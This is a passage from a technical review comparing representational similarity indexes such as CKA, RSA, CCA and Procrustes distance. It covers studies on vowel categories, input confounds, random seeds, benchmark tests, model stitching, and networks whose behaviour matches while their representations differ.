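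The researchers merged the 28 English categories into 12, using a standard scheme that groups vowels by the words they occur in. Every score rose, by 0.077 on average, but the six weakest representations gained 0.12 and the six strongest only 0.03. Scores near 0.9 have little room to rise, which may partly explain the uneven gains. The lead of a strong speech model over its untrained versions shrank from 0.317 to 0.224, so a paper that used 12 categories would report a smaller benefit from training than one that used 28.

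### Minimum durations and best layers

Researchers often discard very short vowels because their resonances are hard to measure. Khaous and Wisniewski varied the minimum duration from 0 to 100 milliseconds for eight of the representations. In Polish, the only language where the spectral features were ahead, their lead over the speech model shrank from 0.047 to 0.002. The ranking of the fifteen languages by the speech model's lead also changed, with a rank correlation of 0.51 between the rankings at 0 and 100 milliseconds.

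Across languages, the bias in which vowels the rule removed had almost no correlation (0.12) with how unevenly the rule affected the representations. The researchers expected the largest effect in Russian, where unstressed vowels are often short and indistinct. The rule did remove the most vowels there, but Russian ranked only fourth in how unevenly its representations were affected. Checking which vowels were removed is therefore not enough to tell whether the rule matters, and researchers have to recompute the scores with several thresholds.

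Choosing the best layer also favours the speech models, which have 13 or 25 layers to search, over the spectral features, which have one. Khaous and Wisniewski estimate that reporting each at its best layer accounts for 46% of the typical margin between them. They are inconsistent about whether this changes any winner. In the main text, they report that none of 32 paired comparisons holds when layers are matched, but in an appendix they report that no baseline seriously challenges a speech model with either best or matched layers.

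The effect is clearer in a test on dSprites, a set of computer-generated images whose correct arrangement is known exactly. At its best layers, the image classifier ResNet-50 scored 0.73, ahead of the raw pixels at 0.69. When the researchers compared all models at the same relative depth, ResNet-50 fell to 0.61, and two other trained models, DINOv2 and CLIP, fell to 0.45 and 0.47. A fixed depth can understate the score of a model whose useful layers are elsewhere, but the pixels also scored higher than all three models when the researchers chose layers by a leave-one-out procedure, which avoids choosing and scoring a layer on the same data.

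### Inputs that already fall into groups

Untrained networks can get high similarity scores because they pass on similarities already present in the inputs. Two photographs of a blue sky have similar pixels, so the first layer of almost any network will give them similar activations. If the inputs fall into obvious groups, two networks can look alike in their early layers even if they have learned nothing in common.

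In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) found that CKA for the first layer of ResNet-18 was higher between two random networks than between two related trained ones. They made the random networks by adding strong noise to the weights of a trained network, and CKA between them was 0.99. CKA between the trained network and a version fine-tuned on similar images was 0.95. This example used only 20 images, so sampling could have inflated both scores.

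They correct for the inputs by regression. Let K₀ be the table of similarities between the raw inputs, and K the corresponding table for a layer. They subtract as much of K₀ from K as a linear fit can explain:

K′ = K − αK₀, where α = ⟨K, K₀⟩/⟨K₀, K₀⟩

The correction applies the same subtraction to the second network's table, L, and CKA or RSA is then computed from the corrected tables. For CKA, the correction also removes any negative eigenvalues the subtraction creates. It lowered the random pair's score to 0.43 and the trained pair's to 0.72, which reversed their order.

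A simplified example, which leaves out the eigenvalue step, shows why the correction makes such a difference. Suppose K = 3K₀ + E and L = 3K₀ + F, where K₀, E and F all have size 1, and E and F are unrelated to K₀. If E and F are also unrelated to each other, the networks have nothing in common beyond the inputs, but CKA is still 0.90. If E and F have a cosine of 0.8, CKA rises only to 0.98. Subtracting 3K₀ from both tables and comparing what remains gives 0 in the first case and 0.8 in the second.

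In a larger test, Cui and colleagues compared a classifier trained on ImageNet with 50 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. They measured the share of these pairs that scored clearly higher than pairs of random networks. The correction raised this share, averaged over eight blocks of layers, from 24% to 50% for CKA and from 2% to 25% for RSA. Nearly all the improvement was in the first four blocks.

They also fine-tuned the multilingual model XLM-RoBERTa separately on English, Spanish, Polish and Russian data. They expected the model to change least for text that most resembled English, measured by how poorly a classifier distinguished the two. The rank correlation between this resemblance and the similarity of the model before and after fine-tuning was −0.36 with ordinary CKA and 0.92 with the correction, though four languages provide only limited evidence. In another test, which used similarity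 to predict differences in accuracy on corrupted images, the correction raised the average correlation only from 0.139 to 0.145.

The method assumes that the input similarities simply add to whatever the network contributes, which is less plausible in deeper layers. Ordinary CKA measures whether two networks arrange the inputs alike, while the corrected version measures whether they depart from the original arrangement in the same way. If both networks left the arrangement unchanged, ordinary CKA would be 1, but the corrected tables would be all zeros and the score undefined.

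### Different features that produce the same distances

Subtracting pixel similarities doesn't help when two networks use different features of the inputs that happen to produce the same distances between them. *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of one system that responds only to how shiny objects are and another only to their shape. Light bulbs and balloons are both shiny and round, while dogs are neither, so the two systems would have similar tables of distances on these inputs.

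In one experiment, researchers trained classifiers on the ten categories of CIFAR-10. One network learned from ordinary photographs. For another, they added a single pixel to each image, at a position that revealed its category. They chose the ten positions so that categories whose representations were far apart in the first network also had pixels far apart in the image.

The second network learned to rely entirely on the pixel, classifying images almost perfectly with it and at about chance without it. Yet when the test images included the pixel, the RSA score between the two networks was about as high as between two ordinary networks. The score was low when the researchers removed the pixel from the test images, and much lower when the pixel positions didn't match the first network's distances.

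The distances were alike, and RSA measured them correctly, but it would be a mistake to infer that the networks recognize objects in the same way. The correction from Cui and colleagues probably wouldn't prevent this mistake, since one pixel hardly changes the overall similarity between two photographs. Switching to CKA probably wouldn't either, because CKA compares nearly the same information.

Dujmović and colleagues repeated the experiment with recordings from the macaque inferior temporal cortex, a brain region involved in recognizing objects. A network that relied on a small patch in each image matched the recordings as well as a network trained on ordinary photographs. In both experiments, however, the researchers had positioned the patches to copy the distances they wanted to match, which is unlikely to happen by accident.

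Their last experiment is more worrying because they placed the pixels using only the category hierarchy, not the brain data. Pixels for living things were near one another, and pixels for faces were closer together than those for bodies. A network trained on these images matched recordings from the human inferior temporal cortex as well as an ordinary network did. Colour, texture and shape could all follow the same hierarchy in natural photographs, so a high score may not reveal which of them a network uses.

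As Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge, these experiments don't show that such confounds explain any published result. Grant, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Use case determines the validity of neural systems comparisons*, describe the experiments as isolated counterexamples whose relevance to other methods is unclear. But their own analysis raises a similar concern, because they found that wide networks trained on different tasks look similar under RSA if their starting weights are large, and dissimilar if those weights are small. When the starting weights are large, training tends to change the hidden layer little, so the layer mostly keeps the arrangement of the inputs.

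Testing more kinds of inputs can reveal a confound that changing the index would not. Removing the pixel was enough to separate the two classifiers. With natural photographs, researchers could look for images that are similar in shape but different in texture, or the reverse, and check whether the similarity score stays high.

### Does the choice of inputs matter more than the index?

Khaous and Wisniewski conclude that what researchers compare matters more than how they compare it. RSA, CKA and Procrustes ranked their 27 representations almost identically, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.97. The speech models led the spectral features by 9.4% of the index's scale under RSA, 8.7% under CKA and 6.7% under Procrustes, a range of 2.7 percentage points. The lead varied more across random sets of 14 English vowels, with the middle half of the values spanning 10.7 points.

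The evidence is weaker for rankings than for the size of the lead. Much of the agreement between the indexes comes from the obvious difference between trained and untrained networks. Without the untrained networks and the image model, the rank correlations between indexes for the remaining 16 representations fall to between 0.78 and 0.91, and to between 0.64 and 0.86 in English alone. Rankings from two random sets of 14 English vowels have a correlation of 0.84, about the same as the closest pair of indexes. The choice of vowels clearly disturbs the ranking more than the choice of index only when the sets are very small, with a correlation of 0.31 for sets of five.

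Choices within an index are also part of the comparison method. Switching between two distance conventions in RSA moved the lead by 7.2 points. Changing the minimum duration moved it by 8.6 points (95% interval −4.1 to 21.1), so duration could matter more than the choice of vowels. The interval for the choice of vowels is much narrower, but it covers only repeated draws from one language, not differences between languages.

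The three indexes are also closely related. None belongs to the CCA family, which couldn't have been used because there were at most 28 rows, fewer than the number of neurons in nearly every representation. Averaging over many instances of each vowel also removes most of the extreme inputs that can dominate CKA. The experiment therefore excluded two of the main reasons why indexes disagree elsewhere.

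In several of those cases, different indices gave conflicting results on identical inputs. This happened with the CLS vectors of multilingual BERT, the upper layers of Normformer and the brain recordings that Cloos and colleagues used.

*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik et al., 2024) provides independent evidence that inputs matter too. Ciernik and colleagues measured CKA between all pairs of 64 vision models on 23 image datasets. The pairs' similarities on one dataset had an average correlation of 0.76 with their similarities on another, so the order of the pairs was fairly stable but far from fixed. Linear CKA, RBF CKA and RSA agreed closely, but this comparison used averages over datasets, which can hide disagreements on any one of them.

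They also found that the link between accuracy and similarity depended on the dataset. On datasets from a single domain, such as flowers, models with similar accuracy tended to have similar representations, but on ImageNet many pairs of accurate models had quite different ones. Two studies using the same models and index could therefore disagree about whether better models become more alike if they used different datasets.

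Khaous and Wisniewski's ranking of choices may not hold outside speech. Their results on choosing and merging vowels come from English alone, and the layer effect is the only one they tested in another domain. Merging categories is also irrelevant when each row is a single input, as in most comparisons of translated sentences, though researchers still have to choose the sentences and how to pool their tokens. The apparent importance of each choice also depends on how widely a study varies it. Researchers who try hundreds of random vowel sets but only three related indexes are more likely to find a large effect of the inputs than researchers who try a few sensible vowel sets and indexes as different as CCA and CKA.

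## Testing the indexes where the right answer is known

Phoneticians already know which vowels resemble one another, so the vowel study had a reference for judging its representations. Most layers have no such reference, so researchers test an index on comparisons whose answer they believe they know. They train the same network twice, delete part of a representation, or teach networks to rely on different clues, and then check whether the scores match the expected answer. Every widely used index fails some of these tests, and some of the supposed right answers have turned out to be doubtful.

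### Two networks that differ only in their random seed

A random seed is a number that determines a network's starting weights and usually the order of its training examples. Early work found little in common between the intermediate layers of networks that differ only in their seed, although such networks tend to reach about the same accuracy and so might be expected to have similar layers. Raghu and colleagues compared the layers using SVCCA, while Wang and colleagues searched in 2018 for groups of neurons in two networks that could reproduce each other's activations.

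Kornblith and colleagues argued that the indexes were at fault and proposed a sanity check. For each layer of one network, an index should rate the layer at the same depth in a second network as most similar. They trained ten image classifiers with ten layers each and counted how often each index did so, leaving the output layer out of the comparison. They repeated the test on ten Transformers trained to translate from English to German, using representations from four points in each of the 12 sublayers.

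| Source of the representation | Mean squared CCA | SVCCA | PWCCA | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | 10.6% | 15.1% | 11.1% | 99.3% |
| Transformer, after normalization | 87.8% | 85.4% | 88.5% | 78.6% |
| Transformer, after scaling | 87.8% | 86.9% | 88.9% | 95.6% |
| Transformer, after attention or feed-forward step | 95.3% | 90.8% | 96.1% | 86.0% |
| Transformer, after adding the result back | 95.2% | 84.7% | 87.0% | 73.6% |

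On the image classifiers, CKA almost always identified the right layer. PWCCA did no better than guessing among the nine layers, which would be right 11.1% of the time. SVCCA was right 15.1% of the time when it averaged the squared correlations and 9.9% when it averaged the correlations themselves. No other threshold for discarding components revealed the order of the layers.

On the Transformers, every CCA-type index did well, and PWCCA beat linear CKA at three of the four points. Layer width is the most likely reason for the contrast with the image classifier. All the Transformer layers have the same width, but the image classifier's first layer has 16,384 neurons if each position in the image counts separately, and its last layer before the output has 64. With 50,000 training images, the null baseline of mean squared CCA is about 0.33 for any comparison between the first layer and a narrower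 one, but only 0.001 between two 64-neuron layers. A wide layer can therefore appear to be the best match for almost any other layer. If width is the reason, the 11.1% reflects the use of CCA on layers of unequal width more than it reflects how alike networks with different seeds are.

### Seeds, depth and deleted components

Ding and colleagues studied the same problem in BERT, where every layer has 768 neurons, by comparing five pairs of models that differed only in their pretraining seed. By PWCCA, layer 7 of one model was farther from layer 7 of the other than from any layer of its own model. By CKA, the two layer 7s were closer to each other than layer 7 was to layer 4 or 10 of the same model. Procrustes distance fell in between and distinguished layers only when they were at least four or five layers apart.

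That result favours CKA, but a test by Ding and colleagues doesn't. They deleted the principal components of BERT's last layer one after another, starting with the smallest. To measure the damage, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a representation, to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. They counted a deletion as detected once the distance from the original representation exceeded the average distance between models with different seeds.

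| Index | Share of components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| None deleted | 0% | 80% |
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

Guessing would be right half the time, so the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing by the time CKA detected a change. By then, only about 23 of the 768 components were left.

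The cause is again CKA's weighting by squared eigenvalues. The score between a representation and a copy with some components deleted is

CKA = √(Σλᵢ² over the kept components / Σλᵢ² over all components)

Suppose 23 components have a variance of 10 each and the other 745 have a variance of 0.3 each. Deleting the 745 removes almost half of the total variance, but CKA is still 0.99, while squared Procrustes distance rises to 0.58. PWCCA changes only if the calculation counts each deleted direction as a correlation of zero, because the remaining directions still match perfectly.

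CKA succeeds in one test and fails in the other for the same reason. New seeds mostly change the weak components, and CKA gives those components little weight whether or not the change is harmless.

### Correlating an index with behaviour

These two tests depend on intuitions about what should count as similar. Ding and colleagues replaced them with a general procedure that uses behaviour as the judge:

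1. Collect a set of representations that vary in some way, such as seed or depth.
2. Choose a behaviour f that gives each one a number, such as the accuracy of a probe.
3. Take the representation with the highest accuracy as the reference, A.
4. For every other representation B, compute the difference in behaviour |f(A) − f(B)| and the distance d(A, B).
5. Report the rank correlation between the two.

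The comparisons start from the best representation because two models with equally low accuracy may make different mistakes and have little in common.

The table shows the rank correlations. A dash means that there were more neurons than inputs, so PWCCA could not be computed.

| What varies | Behaviour | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT's seed and layer | Probe, question answering | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
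| BERT's seed and layer | Probe, film reviews | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| BERT's seed and deleted components | Probe, film reviews | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| BERT's fine-tuning seed | Accuracy on HANS | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| BERT's pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| BERT's pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
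| ResNet's seed and layer | Probe, CIFAR-100 | 0.49 | 0.51 | – |
| ResNet's seed and layer | Probe, house numbers | 0.36 | 0.37 | – |
| ResNet's seed | Accuracy on corrupted images | 0.06 | 0.04 | – |

Ding and colleagues recommend Procrustes distance because it is consistent. It comes first in only one of the six language tests but never comes last. Its average lead is small (0.58, against 0.56 for CKA and 0.54 for PWCCA) and depends on which tests are included. More tests with deleted components would have favoured PWCCA.

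The high correlations in the first two rows are also less impressive than they look, because probe accuracy in BERT depends strongly on depth and only weakly on the seed. An index that only counted the layers between two representations would probably get high correlations in those rows too.

No index passes the antonym, numerical or corrupted-image tests. In the numerical test, the correlations at most layers were not statistically significant, even though the models' accuracy varied a good deal. Ding and colleagues suggest that there may have been too little variation to detect, or that the effects of two seeds at once are harder to track. A network's accuracy on unusual inputs may also depend on features that ordinary inputs hardly activate. If so, no index could detect the difference from representations of ordinary inputs.

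### Some differences between seeds are real

The HANS result bears directly on the dispute about seeds. HANS is a set of sentence pairs designed to detect models that rely on shared words to judge whether one sentence implies another. "The judge thanked the clerk" and "The clerk thanked the judge" share every word, but neither implies the other. McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT 100 times with different seeds. The resulting models performed about equally on ordinary test sentences, but their accuracy on pairs like this one ranged from zero to nearly 60%.

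Ding and colleagues computed the distances between these models using only ordinary sentences, and the distances still predicted accuracy on HANS. At most layers, PWCCA predicted it significantly better than Procrustes did, and Procrustes did better than CKA. So at least some of PWCCA's sensitivity to seeds, which had looked like a defect, reflects real differences in what the models learned.

This weakens the layer-matching test as a way of choosing between indexes. An index scores well on the test by rating corresponding layers as similar, and the easiest way to do this is to ignore whatever the seed changed. CKA's 99.3% shows that corresponding layers share their strong components, but it doesn't show that the remaining differences are noise.

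This evidence is also limited because the 100 models shared their pretraining and differed only in fine-tuning, whereas Kornblith and colleagues trained each network from scratch. When Ding and colleagues varied both the pretraining and fine-tuning seeds, the correlations mostly disappeared. They showed that a different seed can change a network in ways that matter and that an index can sometimes detect, but they didn't show that PWCCA's large distances between networks trained from different seeds are generally meaningful.

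### Six tests and no overall winner

The largest set of tests so far comes from Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *ReSi*, a benchmark that applies 24 indexes to 14 network architectures and seven datasets. It covers vision models, language models and graph networks, which classify items using the links between them. The benchmark consists of six tests:

- **Accuracy difference.** Models trained with different seeds should look less similar the more their accuracy differs.
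- **Output difference.** The same, but with differences between the models' individual predictions.
- **Random labels.** Models trained on correct labels should look more like one another than like models that memorized random ones.
- **Shortcuts.** Some models train on data where an added feature gives away the answer. They should look different from models that couldn't rely on it.
- **Augmentation.** Models that trained on distorted inputs should look different from models that didn't.
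- **Layer order.** Within one network, neighbouring layers should look more similar than distant ones.

The right answer comes from the networks' behaviour in the first two tests, and from how the researchers trained the networks or the positions of the layers in the other four. The table gives results for GraphSAGE (a graph network), BERT with CLS vectors, and ResNet18, in that order. For the random-label, shortcut and augmentation tests, a score of 1 means that the index rated every pair from the same group as more similar than every pair from different groups. The other rows are rank correlations, with the sign chosen so that higher is better.

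| Test | PWCCA | Linear CKA | k-NN Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy difference | −0.05, −0.33, −0.02 | 0.27, −0.06, 0.36 | 0.28, 0.17, −0.11 |
| Output difference | 0.38, −0.32, 0.13 | 0.58, 0.48, 0.30 | 0.42, 0.54, 0.36 |
| Random labels | 0.44, 0.27, 0.81 | 0.66, 0.59, 1.00 | 0.43, 0.35, 1.00 |
| Shortcuts | 0.43, 0.32, 0.99 | 1.00, 0.38, 1.00 | 0.83, 0.64, 1.00 |
| Augmentation | 0.57, 0.35, 0.90 | 0.75, 0.61, 0.90 | 0.88, 0.39, 0.79 |
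| Layer order | 1.00, 1.00, 0.11 | 0.89, 0.96, 0.87 | 0.97, 0.96, 0.55 |

PWCCA orders the layers of GraphSAGE and BERT perfectly but almost fails on ResNet18. ResNet18's layers vary in size, so this may be the same problem as in the layer-matching test. PWCCA's results also show that success in one test implies little about success in another. On BERT, it orders the layers perfectly but gives higher similarity scores to models whose outputs differ more.

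Across all the tests and datasets, CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for vision models and eleventh for graph networks. Jaccard similarity did best for vision models, although researchers rarely use it there. Procrustes distance consistently ranked in the top half, which fits the earlier results from Ding and colleagues. RSA and SVCCA didn't stand out.

Small choices within an index could matter as much as the choice between indexes. Klabunde and colleagues tested Procrustes distance with and without scaling each representation to unit norm. In the output-difference test on GraphSAGE, the correlation was 0.63 with scaling and −0.18 without. In the random-label test on BERT, leaving out the scaling raised the score from 0.49 to 0.86, presumably because memorizing labels changes the overall size of the activations.

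The accuracy and output tests use little data. *From Layers to Networks* (2026), which uses the benchmark to test new indexes that compare whole networks, notes that each setting has only 45 pairs of models, all formed from the same ten. Most of the accuracy correlations in the table are not statistically significant. Changing the seed also tends to change ordinary test accuracy only slightly, so an index may have little to detect. The layer-order test has clearer results but is easier to pass, since neighbouring layers would probably be similar even in an untrained network.

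### Separating families of models

A newer kind of test uses a model's architecture and training method as the right answer. Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, compared 35 vision models, all trained on ImageNet. They sorted these into six families, such as convolutional networks trained with labels and transformers trained without them. For each index, they calculated

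d′ = (average similarity within families − average similarity between families) / √(½(σ²_within + σ²_between))

where σ² is the variance of the scores. A d′ of 4 means that two models from the same family are typically more similar than two from different families by four standard deviations.

| Index | d′ |
|---|---|
| RSA | 3.95 |
| Linear CKA | 3.91 |
| Soft matching | 3.59 |
| Procrustes | 2.96 |
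| Linear regression | 2.09 |
| PWCCA | 1.55 |
| SVCCA | 1.02 |

Soft matching pairs up individual neurons, so it doesn't even allow a rotation. Among indexes that map one representation onto another, scores fall as the mapping becomes more flexible, from pairing neurons to rotation to any linear transformation. A flexible mapping can undo the differences that distinguish one architecture from another. The results were similar for brain scans, where the task was to tell visual regions apart across four people. The researchers left PWCCA and SVCCA out of that comparison because there were many voxels relative to the number of images, which inflated their scores.

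These results show which indexes are useful for recognizing a model's family, but an index with a low d′ is not necessarily wrong. Different architectures may make the same information linearly available while arranging it differently, and a high CCA similarity between them would then be accurate. Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Measuring the Measures*, a shorter study of the same models, that the idea that families should cluster is a human intuition, and that models from different families may converge.

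Wu and colleagues combined all seven indexes into one score by reinforcing similarities that appeared in several of them. The combined score had a d′ of 12.42, about three times that of the best single index. But when they clustered the models by this score, convolutional networks trained without labels were closer to transformers trained without labels than to convolutional networks trained with labels. The high d′ may also be partly due to the procedure, which strengthens links between close neighbours and so tends to sharpen any existing clusters.

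### What a score implies about decoding

The connection between an index and function can also be derived mathematically. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* starts from a target z, a list with one value per input, such as +1 for present tense and −1 for past. One linear decoder estimates z from X, and another estimates it from Y. The two representations agree on z if the decoders' outputs have a large dot product.

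The result depends on whether the decoder is penalized for large weights or for large outputs. If large weights are penalized, the best weights are proportional to Xᵀz, so the decoder's output is proportional to XXᵀz, or Kz in the earlier notation. The other decoder similarly gives Lz. Averaged over random targets whose values are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the dot product of Kz and Lz is ⟨K, L⟩, the numerator of CKA. Dividing by the norms of K and L then gives CKA exactly. If large outputs are penalized instead, the decoder reproduces z equally well along weak and strong directions, and the same calculation gives mean squared CCA for layers of equal width.

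In the four-sentence example, a decoder with heavily penalized weights responds nine times as strongly to topic as to tense in the English representation, because topic has nine times the variance. At the deep layer, the French representation no longer encodes tense, so the French decoder for tense outputs zero and its agreement with the English decoder is zero. CKA is still 0.99 because it averages over all possible targets, and topic dominates the average.

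This gives both indexes a functional meaning, but a rather abstract one, because most random targets correspond to nothing a network would need to compute. A researcher interested in tense could use the same method with tense as the only target and get a more relevant answer than from any average. The study's bounds also show that a small Procrustes distance guarantees a small average difference between decoders, but the reverse holds only if the two tables of dot products differ in few directions. This asymmetry fits what Cloos and colleagues found with brain recordings.

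### Plugging one network into another

Model stitching tests a representation with the later layers of another network instead of a newly trained probe. A researcher takes the early layers of network 1 and the later layers of network 2, freezes both, and trains only a small map connecting them, called a stitcher. If network 2 has an accuracy of 90% on its own and the combination reaches 81%, the stitching score is 81/90, or 0.9.

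Almudévar and Ortega (2026) prove in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* that if the later layers of network 2 make the best possible use of their input, perfect stitching means that the first representation contains all the task information in the second. It doesn't show that the second contains all the task information in the first. For instance, a layer's input can always replace its output, since the layer itself serves as the stitcher, but its output can't always replace its input, because the layer may have discarded information. They therefore stitch in both directions and report the lower score.

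They also prove that two representations equivalent for a detailed task are equivalent for every coarser version of it. For example, if they contain the same information about dog breeds, they contain the same information about whether an image shows a dog. The most detailed task is to reconstruct the input, so two representations that contain the same information about the input are equivalent for every task that depends only on the input. The converse is false, because two networks can solve a task equally well while retaining different irrelevant details, such as the background in one and the lighting in the other.

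Stitching still requires a choice of invariance, because the researcher has to choose the stitcher. A linear stitcher can turn the stretched rectangle back into the original, but one that can only rotate can't. A very flexible stitcher might solve much of the task itself, which would make an early layer look equivalent to a late one. For two languages in a single network, the right choice is to use no stitcher, since the same later layers have to process both. Muller and colleagues came close to this when they reset the upper layers of multilingual BERT.

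### Networks that behave alike but represent differently

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) show in *Not all solutions are created equal* that networks can behave alike without having similar representations, which contradicts an assumption behind tests based on behaviour. They study linear networks with one hidden layer, where the hidden representation is W₁x and the output is W₂W₁x. W₂ can compensate for any invertible change to the hidden representation. Raghu and colleagues made a similar argument for ignoring stretches.

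A hidden layer can also carry information from the input that the task doesn't require, as long as that information doesn't affect the next layer's output. Braun and colleagues used this to find a network that solved its task perfectly while its hidden representations formed the shape of an elephant. When they moved at random among networks with the same outputs, the RSA scores between those networks varied just as unpredictably as the scores between networks with different outputs.

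An index unaffected by stretching doesn't solve this problem. Suppose two networks share 100 neurons, and each has another 100 that no later layer uses. All the neurons are uncorrelated with one another. The outputs are identical, but mean CCA is only 0.5. CKA is also 0.5 if the unused neurons have the same variance as the others, and 0.01 if they have ten times the variance. All of these scores are correct, because half of each representation is different.

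A nonlinear network's hidden representations can also change without changing its predictions. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognize handwritten digits, then changed its weights until the hidden representations of 1,024 images together looked like two elephants. The network's predicted digit for each training image did not change. They could also scramble the table of similarities while keeping the network's outputs exactly the same, by rescaling neurons, duplicating them or adding neurons that have no effect on later layers.

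These networks are artificial, and ordinary training may seldom produce anything like them. Braun and colleagues looked for a pressure that would rule them out. Good performance on new data doesn't, and neither does robustness to noise in the inputs. Robustness to noise in the weights does, because in the linear network the expected error is then

(‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² + c)/2P

where X here has one column per input, P is the number of inputs and c doesn't depend on the weights. The solutions with the smallest error all have the same table of dot products between inputs, so they differ only by a rotation and would have a CKA of 1. Methods that keep weights small could have a similar effect, and gradient descent from small starting weights may favour such solutions. The proof covers only the linear case, and it concerns which solutions are best, without showing that training finds them.

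Braun and colleagues also found the reverse, that networks with identical hidden representations can produce different outputs, since W₂ may differ. This does not contradict Almudévar and Ortega's proof that equivalent representations are functionally equivalent, because the two studies define function differently. Almudévar and Ortega mean what a suitable later layer could compute from a representation, while Braun and colleagues mean what the network actually outputs.

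Networks can differ in how their parts interact as well as in their representations. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) constructs two networks of four on/off units. In the first, each unit takes input from the other three. In the second, each unit after the first copies the one before it. Both networks map inputs to outputs in the same way from all 16 starting states, but a measure of how far the units act as an integrated whole is 0.28 bits for the first network and zero for the second.

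### Behaviour as the judge

Two networks that give different outputs for the same inputs must differ somewhere inside, though possibly only in layers after the one being compared. Networks that give the same outputs may have similar or different hidden layers, so a test that counts high similarity as the right answer whenever behaviour matches can penalize an index for detecting a real difference. Ding and colleagues don't expect correlations close to 1 for a related reason: an index has to respond to every important kind of variation, and each test measures only one. Klabunde and colleagues also warn that models with identical behaviour may work differently inside, which could distort the results of their benchmark.

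Measuring behaviour in more detail helps somewhat. Two models with 80% accuracy may make different mistakes, which the output-difference test can detect even though the accuracy test misses them. HANS separated models that looked alike on ordinary sentences. But even a complete record of outputs would not distinguish the original digit classifier from a copy with duplicated neurons.

Behavioural tests measure how well an index predicts a given behaviour. Of the three indexes, PWCCA best predicted which fine-tuned models would fail on HANS, and CKA best predicted how a probe's accuracy would change with depth. Neither result shows which index describes the representations more accurately.

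Tests are more reliable when the researchers make the change themselves. When Ding and colleagues deleted 97% of the components, they knew how much the representation had changed without relying on the probe. They needed the probe only to show that the change mattered, and it could show this only for film reviews.
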